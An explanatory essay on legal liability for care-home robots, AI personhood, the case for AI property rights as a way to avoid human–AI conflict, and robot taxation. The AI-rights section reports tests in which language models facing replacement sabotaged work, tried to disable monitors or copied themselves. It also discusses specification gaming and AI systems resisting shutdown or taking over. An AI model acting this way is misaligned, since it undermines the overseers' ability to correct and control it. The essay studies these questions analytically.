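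| Cause of the fall | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager ignored a warning light on a sound robot | Home pays | Nobody pays | Home pays |
| Update weakened the grip, despite careful testing | Nobody pays | Maker pays | Home pays |
| No defect, and nobody was careless | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | Home pays |

The home may face fewer claims if it replaces its staff with robots. Employers generally have to pay when their employees carelessly injure someone at work, so the home would be liable if a night assistant had carelessly dropped the resident, even if the manager had done nothing wrong. A robot is not an employee and can't be negligent. The resident therefore has to show that a person was at fault or that the machine was defective, unless her contract with the home gives her more protection.

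### Europe's new rules for makers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the old and new rules will operate side by side. The home's current robots will stay under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, may bring an older robot under the new rules.

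The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. When a court judges whether a robot is defective, it must consider the needs of the people the robot is meant for, so a grip that is safe for a warehouse worker may be defective for a woman of eighty-eight. The court must also consider the robot's ability to learn after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

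A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive treats a maker as having control for as long as it can supply updates. So the ability to change a robot overnight, which gives the maker power over the home, also makes it liable to the residents. This is the directive's best feature, because it makes the company that can fix the software pay for the harm if it fails to do so.

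The resident can't read the robot's code, but if her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

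The maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured resident under the directive. A liability cap like the one in Boston Dynamics' lease might restrict the home's claims, but not hers. If the maker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative instead, which is useful because Chinese companies make most humanoids.

The directive covers injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not invasions of privacy. If a remote operator watched a resident undress, the resident would have to rely on other laws. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for makers of AI systems that surprise even their designers, although countries may remove it for particular types of product.

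A directive requires governments to put its rules into national law. Jones Day reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed the necessary legislation, while ten other countries had published drafts. If a country misses the December deadline, its residents may be unable to rely on the new rules against a private company until their parliament passes the legislation.

### The directive Europe withdrew

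The product rules don't generally apply to the care home, which uses robots but doesn't make or sell them. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to bring negligence claims, including some against businesses that use AI. In certain cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

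Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, which sets safety duties in advance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient to deal with autonomous AI agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

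Kokalari's reply is incomplete, because the AI Act may prevent some injuries but a fine under it would not compensate the person injured. The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak also understated the existing law when she contrasted AI with an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay, because the same directive will cover both from December. A revived liability law would matter most for harms that the product rules leave out, and for claims against businesses that use AI carelessly.

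### California's ban on one excuse

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system has been barred from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls the rule a simple guardrail and cites cases in which AI coaxed children into harming themselves.

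California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents defendants from avoiding liability by blaming a robot's independent decision, but they can still dispute what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. If a robot in a Sacramento care home let go of a resident, the home could argue that no reasonable manager would have expected it to do so. The resident would also have to prove negligence or a defect.

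### The electronic person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making robots themselves liable. Its resolution suggested that, in the long term, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in Chesterman, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*). This was the last option on a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

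The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot that learns from experience may do harm that nobody could have foreseen.
2. Courts may then find nobody negligent, and the victim may be unable to prove a defect.
3. She would therefore have nobody to sue, unless the robot could hold money and owe her compensation.

An electronic person could also spare her from having to work out whether the home, the maker or a software supplier was responsible.

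But the conclusion doesn't follow, because legislators could make an existing company strictly liable instead. Europe's new directive already weakens the second step by holding makers responsible for unexpected learned behaviour and easing the burden of proof. It also makes liable companies responsible "jointly and severally", so the resident can recover the whole sum from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the bill.

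In April 2018 more than 150 experts from 14 European countries signed an open letter against the proposal. They rejected the claim that liability for such damage would be impossible to prove, and thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that the legal models of a company and a trust did not fit robots, because companies and trusts have human beings behind them. The Commission never proposed electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself asked for new AI liability rules but declared it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

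Chesterman agrees that people often exaggerate the gaps in existing law. He thinks companies would shift risks onto electronic persons, as in his example of the self-driving car. Companies already protect their shareholders, who normally can't lose more than they invested, but legislators accept this because it encourages investment in new businesses. A robot does not need such encouragement. He adds that if a central fund paid the robot's debts, the arrangement would resemble compulsory insurance and personhood would be a formality.

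In his newer work, Chesterman compares an algorithm's mistake to a slip of the pen, which still binds the writer. The comparison fits a trading program better than a robot that learns unpredictably, but it explains why software can make contracts for people without becoming a legal person. For now, he would require makers to keep their code traceable, impose strict duties to supervise AI systems, and demand financial security against harm the systems might do.

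### States that rule personhood out

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by law. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood.

Legislators in Ohio, Oklahoma and Missouri have introduced bills against AI personhood. The Ohio bill, from 2025, would also stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel's proposal would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

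These bans change little now, because no American state treats robots as people. They could stop a judge from recognising a robot as a person later, but a future legislature could repeal them. They also leave owners free to put each robot in an ordinary company with very little money and let that company face the lawsuits.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A company with little money has less reason to prevent a large accident. Suppose that a serious failure by a fleet of robots would do €10 million of harm. Precautions costing €50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a failure from 1% to 0.2%. For a company that expects to pay for the harm:

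yearly saving from precautions = fall in the chance of failure × the most the company can lose

The precautions cost €50,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of harm by 0.8 percentage points. A company that can pay the full €10 million in damages would save an average of €80,000 a year with them, so it takes them. A company or electronic person with only €1 million can't lose more than that. It would save an average of only €8,000, so taking the precautions would leave it €42,000 a year worse off.

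| Assets of the liable party | Average yearly saving | Worth spending €50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €8,000 | No |
| €6.25 million | €50,000 | Makes no difference |
| €10 million or more | €80,000 | Yes |

If the failure happens, the poorer defendant's victims also go without €9 million of their compensation. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, because victims who win in court collect little or nothing.

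Apart from money, a maker may be careful because it fears for its reputation or because its engineers do not want to hurt anyone. But an entity created to hold one robot might have no reputation to lose. Whoever controlled the entity, not the robot, would also make the €50,000 decision. As Chesterman points out, a fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to seek financial gain.

### Many small companies, one shared model

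Electronic persons could make this problem worse, according to a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Creating one would cost almost nothing, so an owner could divide its business among many of them. Rules about how much money each must hold would then become ineffective.

If the law required €100,000 of capital per robot, a company with 100 robots would hold €10 million, and the victims of a serious accident could claim all of it. If the owner put each robot in a separate entity, it would still set aside €10 million in total, but the victims of any one robot could claim only €100,000. With five robots in each entity, they could claim only €500,000, so the owner would still avoid paying 95% of a €10 million claim. Zucca likewise finds that entities with a few robots each would preserve most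 of the owner's protection.

Owners have tried this with ordinary companies. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a taxi business that its owner had allegedly split among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance then required by law. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs wanted the owner to pay personally. The court found that the pedestrian's complaint, as written, did not justify this, and left it to the legislature to decide whether taxis needed more insurance. Courts can sometimes make a company's owner pay, usually when the owner has misused the company, but victims can't count on it, as this case shows.

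Zucca is also concerned that many robots may run on the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set aside enough to pay them. But if the danger is a faulty update that reaches every robot, there may be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and then 1,000 at once. The average is still ten a year, but an insurer with only enough saved for twenty claims would fail.

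Care homes can do little to prevent such a failure because they can't inspect or repair the model. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all the losses that the businesses using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm that its defects cause. He estimates that developers bear only a small fraction under current rules. Europe's new directive will probably increase that fraction for physical injuries, though it doesn't ensure that a developer can pay.

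### Insurance, capital and liable developers

Compulsory insurance would most directly help the resident, as compulsory car insurance helps people harmed by drivers who are too poor to pay. It could also restore the company's incentive to be careful. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, cover for the whole €10 million would cost an average of €100,000 a year without the precautions and €20,000 with them. If the insurer checked the robots and set the premium accordingly, even the company with €1 million would save the full €80,000 a year in premiums by taking the precautions.

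If the insurer couldn't tell careful owners from careless ones, it would have to charge both the same premium, and owners would lose their reason to spend €50,000. Insurance would also fail to serve its purpose if the minimum cover were too low, as it was for the New York taxis. Insurers may know too little about new robots to set accurate prices, though claims records and access to the robots' logs would help.

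A minimum capital rule would work in the example only if the liable company had to hold more than €6.25 million and couldn't divide itself up. A small start-up might be unable to raise that much, even if its robots were safer than a larger rival's. The rule could therefore leave care homes with fewer makers to choose from and give the remaining makers more power.

Capital rules can also fail to cover rare disasters. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. A shared failure with a 0.4% chance each year could fall outside that standard, so an insurer might comply without holding any capital against such a failure. Preventing it would then not lower the capital the insurer must hold. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep companies solvent.

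Making the developer liable puts the cost on whoever can fix a defect shared by many robots. But it can't replace the home's liability, because the developer can't stop a manager from ignoring a warning light. A small developer may also be unable to pay damages. Europe's new product rules don't require makers to hold capital or insurance, although countries may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

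These remedies work better together, and none of them requires the law to treat a robot as a person. The maker should pay for defects and the home for careless use, with compulsory insurance high enough to cover a serious injury. Courts should also count the assets of companies under common control together, as Zucca recommends, so that an owner can't reduce what it pays by splitting its fleet among them. The developer would need its own capital to cover shared failures too large for insurers.

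### Legal identity

Alexander and colleagues consider legal identity, a kind of personhood that has little to do with compensation. Legal identity is official recognition as a natural person, which people usually get through birth registration. It brings basic rights, including due process and freedom from slavery.

They think the law can go on treating today's AI systems as objects. But they tentatively suggest legal identity for some future systems, if they are advanced enough and distinct enough to count as individuals. They worry that the law will become incoherent if it treats something that behaves like a person as an object. They ask what would happen if people wanted to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free.

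These examples don't prove that the law would have to change. People become attached to dogs too, and in many places they can leave money in trust for a dog's care without the dog becoming a legal person. A better reason for legal identity would be evidence that a robot had interests of its own. In that case the difference between a company and a natural person would matter, because legislators can abolish a company whenever it stops being useful.

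Giving the robot a legal identity would be a poor answer to the resident's claim. If the robot had a right to freedom from slavery, the home could no longer own it, but the robot might have no money to pay for her hip. A maker that can still update the robot's software should remain liable for defects in that software, whatever the robot's legal status. The maker might argue that it is no more responsible for the robot than parents are for their adult children, but parents don't have this kind of control over their children.

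## Letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as a way to prevent conflict

A robot that could earn and keep money might be able to pay for the resident's hip. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a different reason for the law to let advanced AI systems earn and keep money. They think it could stop people and machines from trying to destroy each other. They would give these systems private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights even though they have no feelings, and the argument for AI systems likewise depends only on how they respond to incentives, not on whether they can suffer.

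### The systems that rights could affect

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how well people could control them in a conflict. People can reliably control a low-power system, even if its goals differ greatly from theirs. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or defeating its owners, but trying would be a serious risk.

They think rights matter only for moderate-power systems. People could switch off a low-power system even if it could own property. A high-power system would have little to fear from people and little to gain by trading with them, so they conclude that if the first candidates for rights were high-power, people would die whether or not they granted those rights.

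They class today's systems as low-power, citing GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could turn off instantly. But they also report that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at breaking into computers to release publicly. A system with that skill might be harder to switch off than GPT-4. They accept that people will probably struggle to tell when moderate-power systems are about to arrive.

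### Why both sides would attack

An AI company prefers a system that shares more of its goals. If one system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch off or retrain the first one. Either would stop that system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the company's side, so the system would have reason to treat people in general as opponents. The company gets most of the benefit from switching the system off, while everyone else shares the danger that it will fight back.

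Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI systems. Each can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, so retraining an AI system or shutting it down counts as one.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

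If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the figures matters, not their exact values. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500, neither side would gain by starting a war against a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a demanding test for their proposal, but it also means that their starting point, in which war is almost certain if AI systems have no rights, follows from the numbers they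 chose.

### Why threats and a right not to be switched off would fail

Threatening to punish an AI system would achieve little if it already expects people to switch it off. A fine would not deter it either if it owned nothing.

A right not to be switched off looks more promising. Suppose the law stopped companies from deleting a system or changing its goals, but still let them put it to work. A company could exploit the system, perhaps by giving most of its computers to a more obedient successor, and the system could obey or attack. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if people exploit the system and it obeys, people get a payoff of 3,500 and the system gets 1,500. The system prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

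Slightly different numbers make this peace impossible. Let W be the prize for attacking an opponent that does not fight back. To make obedience worthwhile, people must give the system more than 1,000 of this prize, but they will exploit it on those terms only if they keep more than 3,000. Together, these conditions require:

W > 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000

At 5,000, a deal is possible. At 3,999, both sides still have reason to attack, but no transfer can satisfy them both. Even when a deal is possible, it oddly leaves people's safety dependent on continuing to exploit the system. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

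The right also creates a commitment problem. Each protection for the system requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later, as the rich rulers in the franchise model were tempted to stop paying the poor. If people expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack soon, while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the historian Thucydides' explanation that Sparta and Athens went to war because Athens's growing power alarmed the Spartans.

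### How trade changes the game

Buyers and sellers face a smaller version of the same dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each gets a payoff of 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays, and 1 if they don't trade. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without a contract neither risks trading. With a contract, a court can make the cheat pay the other party. Each then gets only 2 after the cost of the dispute, so both do better by keeping the agreement.

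A company and an AI system couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make many small bargains. The system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Under current law, the other party could refuse to provide the computing time, and the system's owner could take whatever the system earned. A Roman slave saving to buy his freedom had a similar problem, since his master could take back his savings.

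Each round of trade earns a side a profit of only 3, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack, but trade can continue, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 1,667 × 3 = 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then keep the peace out of self-interest.

An AI system would gain little from contracts if it could not keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise an offer from someone free to damage it would amount to a threat. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the importance of property rights with the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of its prisoners, many of them rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to a merchant could not recover their money once he was in prison, so they grew reluctant to deal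 with the Portuguese at all.

They would withhold some other rights. An AI system with a right to improve itself might suddenly become much stronger than people expected. With a right to privacy, it could hide its abilities, and with a right to reproduce, it could copy itself until it outnumbered humanity. They make no firm recommendation about the right to vote, since foreign companies and many immigrants trade successfully without it. *Against Coercion* would let AI systems modify themselves, but this would remove one of the limits on their power that make trade safer than war.

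### How much trust peace requires

These rights make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking, so it should attack too. The same is true for people if they expect the AI to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, so any hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare instead. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to choose peace because trade pays so much more, and they think that granting rights would signal people's good intentions.

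A simple calculation shows how much trust this takes. Suppose each side thinks there is a chance p that the other will attack immediately, and that otherwise it will trade honestly for as long as trade lasts. If V is the total value of that trade, trading is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × V > 1,000 × p + 5,000 × (1 − p)

| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade | Attacking is better if p is above |
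|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

With 1,667 rounds of trade, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other side will attack is enough to start a war. With twice as many rounds, peace can last even if the two sides are deeply suspicious of each other. Salib and Goldstein's optimism is therefore reasonable if both sides expect to trade for a very long time, but not if trade is only slightly more valuable than war.

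Both sides may also value future trade less than present gains, which economists call discounting. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, then:

value of endless trade = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994, meaning each round must be worth more than 99.94% of the one before. At 99%, even endless trade is worth only 300. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally mean only that peace needed more rounds. That is true at 99.95%, where about 3,583 rounds are enough, but below 99.94% no number of rounds is enough.

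The 99.94% requirement is harder to meet the less often the two sides trade. If they made one bargain a day, they could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, compared with only 0.06% if they made one a year. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of bargains, which helps their case. But the chance that trade will end also lowers d. Even if the two sides traded daily and were otherwise perfectly patient, a 20% chance each year that people would have nothing left to sell would make attacking slightly better than peace.

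The game also makes an attacker give up everything it has earned from trade, because its total is 5,000 no matter when it attacks. In a smaller example in the article's appendix, three rounds of trade are worth 12 and a surprise attack is worth 10. Each side has earned 8 by the start of the last round. If one side could keep that and then attack, it would have 18, compared with 12 from finishing the trade. A war would destroy some earlier gains, but an AI system that had bought its own computers might keep much of what it had earned. The other side would also have grown richer, so there would be more to take from it.

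Peace therefore depends on how much trade each side still expects. Even after 1,667 profitable rounds, an AI system that expected only ten more would have little reason not to attack. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would want to attack before the other did, and fear of this could start the war sooner. Salib and Goldstein accept, in another footnote, that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

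How long the game lasts depends on how long comparative advantage gives people something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It may pay people to maintain its servers if it is short of chips, because that saves computing power for mathematics. But if energy is scarce, it may instead let people starve and use their energy itself.

Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review from 1999 found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But none of these groups could copy its members or become thousands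 of times more productive than the other side, so the evidence is weakest for the situation the proposal is meant to handle.

### Whether AI systems have goals their owners reject

The argument also depends on AI systems having goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, expect most unwanted goals to be inscrutable and to arise by accident when engineers try to train a system to do something else. Engineers reward behaviour during training and hope that the system learns the goal they had in mind. In one case, engineers rewarded an AI system for hitting targets along a boat-race course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

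In another experiment, researchers trained a system to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game, where it could pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Google DeepMind has listed more than 80 cases in which AI systems met a goal as written but not its purpose.

These failures show that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not that a system would fight to continue it. An engineer could switch off the boat without resistance. Tests of language models come closer to the conflict that Salib and Goldstein fear. Researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable the software that monitored them, or tried to copy themselves to another computer.

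Researchers deliberately created these situations, and in some tests they also gave the model the goal that it then protected. The results are good evidence that a system pursuing a goal may resist replacement, but weaker evidence that systems will form lasting goals of their own, which they would need before they could want computing time as payment. In 2026 Salib and Goldstein estimated that the longest plans AI systems could carry out amounted to less than a day of human work. This is little reassurance about the future, because companies are trying hard to build systems that can plan for much longer.

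AI systems could also come into conflict without disobeying anyone, because two hostile groups of people might each build a system that faithfully served them. Private-law rights would do little to prevent that conflict, because a system devoted to its maker would spend its earnings on its maker's goals and would fight if its maker wanted it to.

### When the machines become richer

A system that may keep its earnings can invest them. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth and people own the other 99%. If AI wealth grows by 10% a year and human wealth by 3%, AI wealth catches up when:

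1 × 1.10^t = 99 × 1.03^t, so t ≈ 70 years

| Year | AI share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | The same |
| 35 | 9% | 2.8 times as much |
| 70 | 50% | 7.9 times as much |
| 100 | 88% | 19 times as much |

These growth rates are only an illustration. AI systems don't need to buy food or save for retirement, so they could reinvest more of their income than a family can. If limits on their investments cut their growth to 7% a year, they would take about 120 years to own as much as people do. Either way, people would become much richer than they are today but own a shrinking share of everything. Without the limits, AI systems would own 88% after 100 years, and people would have little bargaining power against them.

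AI systems might instead fail to get rich. If a company could make a million copies of a system, the copies would compete for work, and their pay might fall to the cost of the electricity and chips they used. They would then have little saved and little to lose by attacking. The proposal therefore works only if AI systems earn enough to value peace, but not so much that they no longer need it.

Salib and Goldstein think rights would increase the danger from AI if a moderate-power system used the wealth it accumulated to become a high-power one, which would have no reason to cooperate. Their main reply is that rights make duties enforceable, because a system with money and contracts has something to lose. The law could forbid the system to buy weapons, influence politics or improve itself without supervision, and require it to report how it used its computing power. They want penalties to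 reflect how much a violation would help the system escape control, since a violation such as buying a weapon may do no immediate harm.

They also suggest ways for people to keep an attack risky for AI systems. An off switch that worked only some of the time could deter a risk-averse system. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems much more than it hurt people. But a rich system would have a strong reason to find these defences and try to weaken them before it attacked.

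Another of their examples shows why a stronger AI might still prefer a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gave each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. The cost of war would still make a peaceful division possible, but people could keep at most 28%.

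Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights could only delay a war that would otherwise be almost certain. If people can keep control of AI systems, that comparison is too favourable to rights. Suppose people had a 50% chance of losing a war against a system today but would certainly lose one after it had grown rich. Rights would then have to more than halve the chance of war to make people safer. That might be possible if war were almost inevitable without rights, but it would be hard if the chance of war were already small.

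### Accepting a peaceful loss of power

Barnett, who also warned about wages falling below subsistence, thinks a shift of power could be acceptable if it were peaceful. His *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a practical argument similar to Salib and Goldstein's. Systems that their owners can modify or shut down at any time will want freedom, and they might seek it by escaping to other computers or persuading people to grant it. A legal route to freedom would give them less reason to escape.

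He has since added a moral argument. In a peaceful transition, people would lose most of their share of wealth and influence, but AI systems would not kill them, rob them or take away their rights. He compares people to the landowning aristocrats who lost their dominance after the Industrial Revolution, many of whom invested in industry and lived better than their ancestors. He thinks that if AI systems developed rich minds and preferences, denying them freedom because they were not biological would be arbitrary, just as engineering a child to exist only as its parents' servant would be wrong.

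Barnett accepts that people have far more experience of children than of AI systems, and should therefore grant AI systems freedoms gradually. He also thinks the law should restrict systems that behave dangerously. But his comparison with aristocrats is too comforting. The aristocrats who prospered did so under governments that continued to protect their property, whereas many Russian nobles lost theirs after the revolution of 1917. The new industrialists also needed the same air, water and food as the aristocrats, but an AI system might have no use for them.

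Even if the systems were generous, people would depend on that generosity, which is Sparrow's objection to a kind machine master. Barnett could reply that most people already live under governments and companies they can't resist individually. This is true, but those institutions still need people to run them.

### Objections to the rights themselves

Some opponents think that AI systems can't qualify for rights at all. Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, argues that an AI without emotions has no moral rights and shouldn't have legal ones. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, go further and argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights. These objections are strong against claims that people currently wrong their robots, but less effective against Salib and Goldstein, who want to give AI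 systems rights for people's benefit, much as the law gives rights to companies.

Other critics worry more about the consequences. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre set out legal, ethical and scientific problems with AI personhood in *The Rights Monster*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whose warnings Salib and Goldstein cite, has said that people demanding rights for AI systems "are making a huge mistake". Rights could be hard to withdraw once AI systems had become employers, customers and lenders, because many people would lose money if the systems lost their property.

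Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly unite against AI systems after a frightening attack, and that giving the systems rights would not prevent this. But if people could withdraw those rights whenever they were frightened, the systems would have less reason to trust them. People's wish to keep trading would be the strongest protection for the rights, and it might not survive a panic. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile rights with safety by using due process and balancing competing rights. A hearing before a shutdown could reassure a peaceful system that nobody would switch it off on a whim. It would also give a dangerous system time to act, so the law would need an exception for emergencies that people could not easily abuse.

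It is difficult to decide when to grant AI systems property and contract rights. Salib and Goldstein would do so before the systems reach moderate power, and perhaps as soon as they can use the rights well. Acting early would be more convincing than a promise, because people would give up valuable free labour. But AI systems can make foolish bargains. In one recent case, a customer talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Most American states let children cancel contracts, and an AI system that was as easy to fool might need similar protection.

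Lawmakers would also have to decide who would hold the rights. A single AI system might run the care home's dozen robots and ten thousand others. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count such systems, but suggest that identical copies acting together might count as one decision-maker. Giving each robot its own account would limit how much an injured resident could claim, just as splitting a fleet among many companies does. If all the robots shared one account, she could claim against much more money, but she would also be dealing with a very powerful organisation.

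Contracts with AI systems could shift power in the care home without giving any to the residents. The manager might hire the system directly and avoid the maker's fees. But once she had dismissed her night staff, the system could raise its price, just as the maker could have. If the maker had secretly trained the system to favour it, the maker would still control the robots, even though the law treated the system as an independent business.

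## Taxing robots and sharing their income

People who own no robots could receive part of what robots earn, whether or not the law ever lets robots own money. A government could tax the robots, tax the income or spending of people who profit from them, or give the public shares in companies. Any of these policies might provide the same monthly payment to a care assistant who lost her job, but each would affect the rest of the economy differently.

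A robot tax makes robots more expensive, so the care home leases fewer and keeps more of its human assistants, who keep earning wages, although residents may pay more for their care. Under the other methods, the home can use as many robots as it likes, and the gains are shared afterwards.

| | Investment | Inequality | Dependence on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Fewer robots | Protects wages that robots would push down | Low while people keep their jobs |
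| Tax on capital income | Less saving of every kind | Takes most from the rich | High if people live on benefits |
| Tax on consumption | Little effect on saving | Falls if everyone gets an equal payment | High if people live on benefits |
| Public fund that buys shares | Little effect if it pays the market price | Gives profits to people without capital | High, because politicians set the payments |
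| Shares in personal accounts | Little effect if the accounts pay the market price | Gives capital to people without any | Lower, because people own the shares |

The main difference between taxes on capital income and on consumption is that a capital income tax takes a larger share of people's money the longer they save. Suppose a woman saves €100 for thirty years at 5%, which would grow to €432 untaxed. A 40% tax on each year's return would leave her with €243, or 44% less. If she saved for only one year, she would lose only about 2%. The tax therefore discourages the saving that pays for new machines. A 25% consumption tax reduces what she can buy by a fifth, whether she spends the money now or in thirty years.

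Consumption taxes usually hurt poor people more, because they spend most of what they earn. Sharing the revenue equally among everyone can reverse this. If one person buys €10,000 of goods a year and another buys €100,000, a 25% tax raises €27,500. Splitting the money equally gives each of them €13,750, which leaves the poorer person €11,250 better off after paying €2,500 in tax.

### Why economists want only a small robot tax

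Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2017 that governments should tax robots to replace the taxes that workers stop paying when they lose their jobs. Economists who favour a robot tax usually have other reasons, one of which is that governments tend to tax work more heavily than machines. Suppose a care assistant costs the care home €18 an hour, including €3 in payroll taxes, and a robot does the same work for €16. The home chooses the robot, although the assistant would be cheaper if neither were taxed. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing the use of AI, defines a robot tax as one that removes this bias. Cutting payroll taxes would also remove it, but would reduce government revenue. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) points out that firms with robots still pay taxes on their profits, their sales and the wages of their remaining staff.

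Another reason, given in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022), is that tax authorities know what people earn but not what they could earn. They therefore cannot tax every kind of work at its own rate. According to a classic result from 1971, a government that could do so should not tax the machines firms use. It should let firms produce as much as they can and then redistribute the proceeds.

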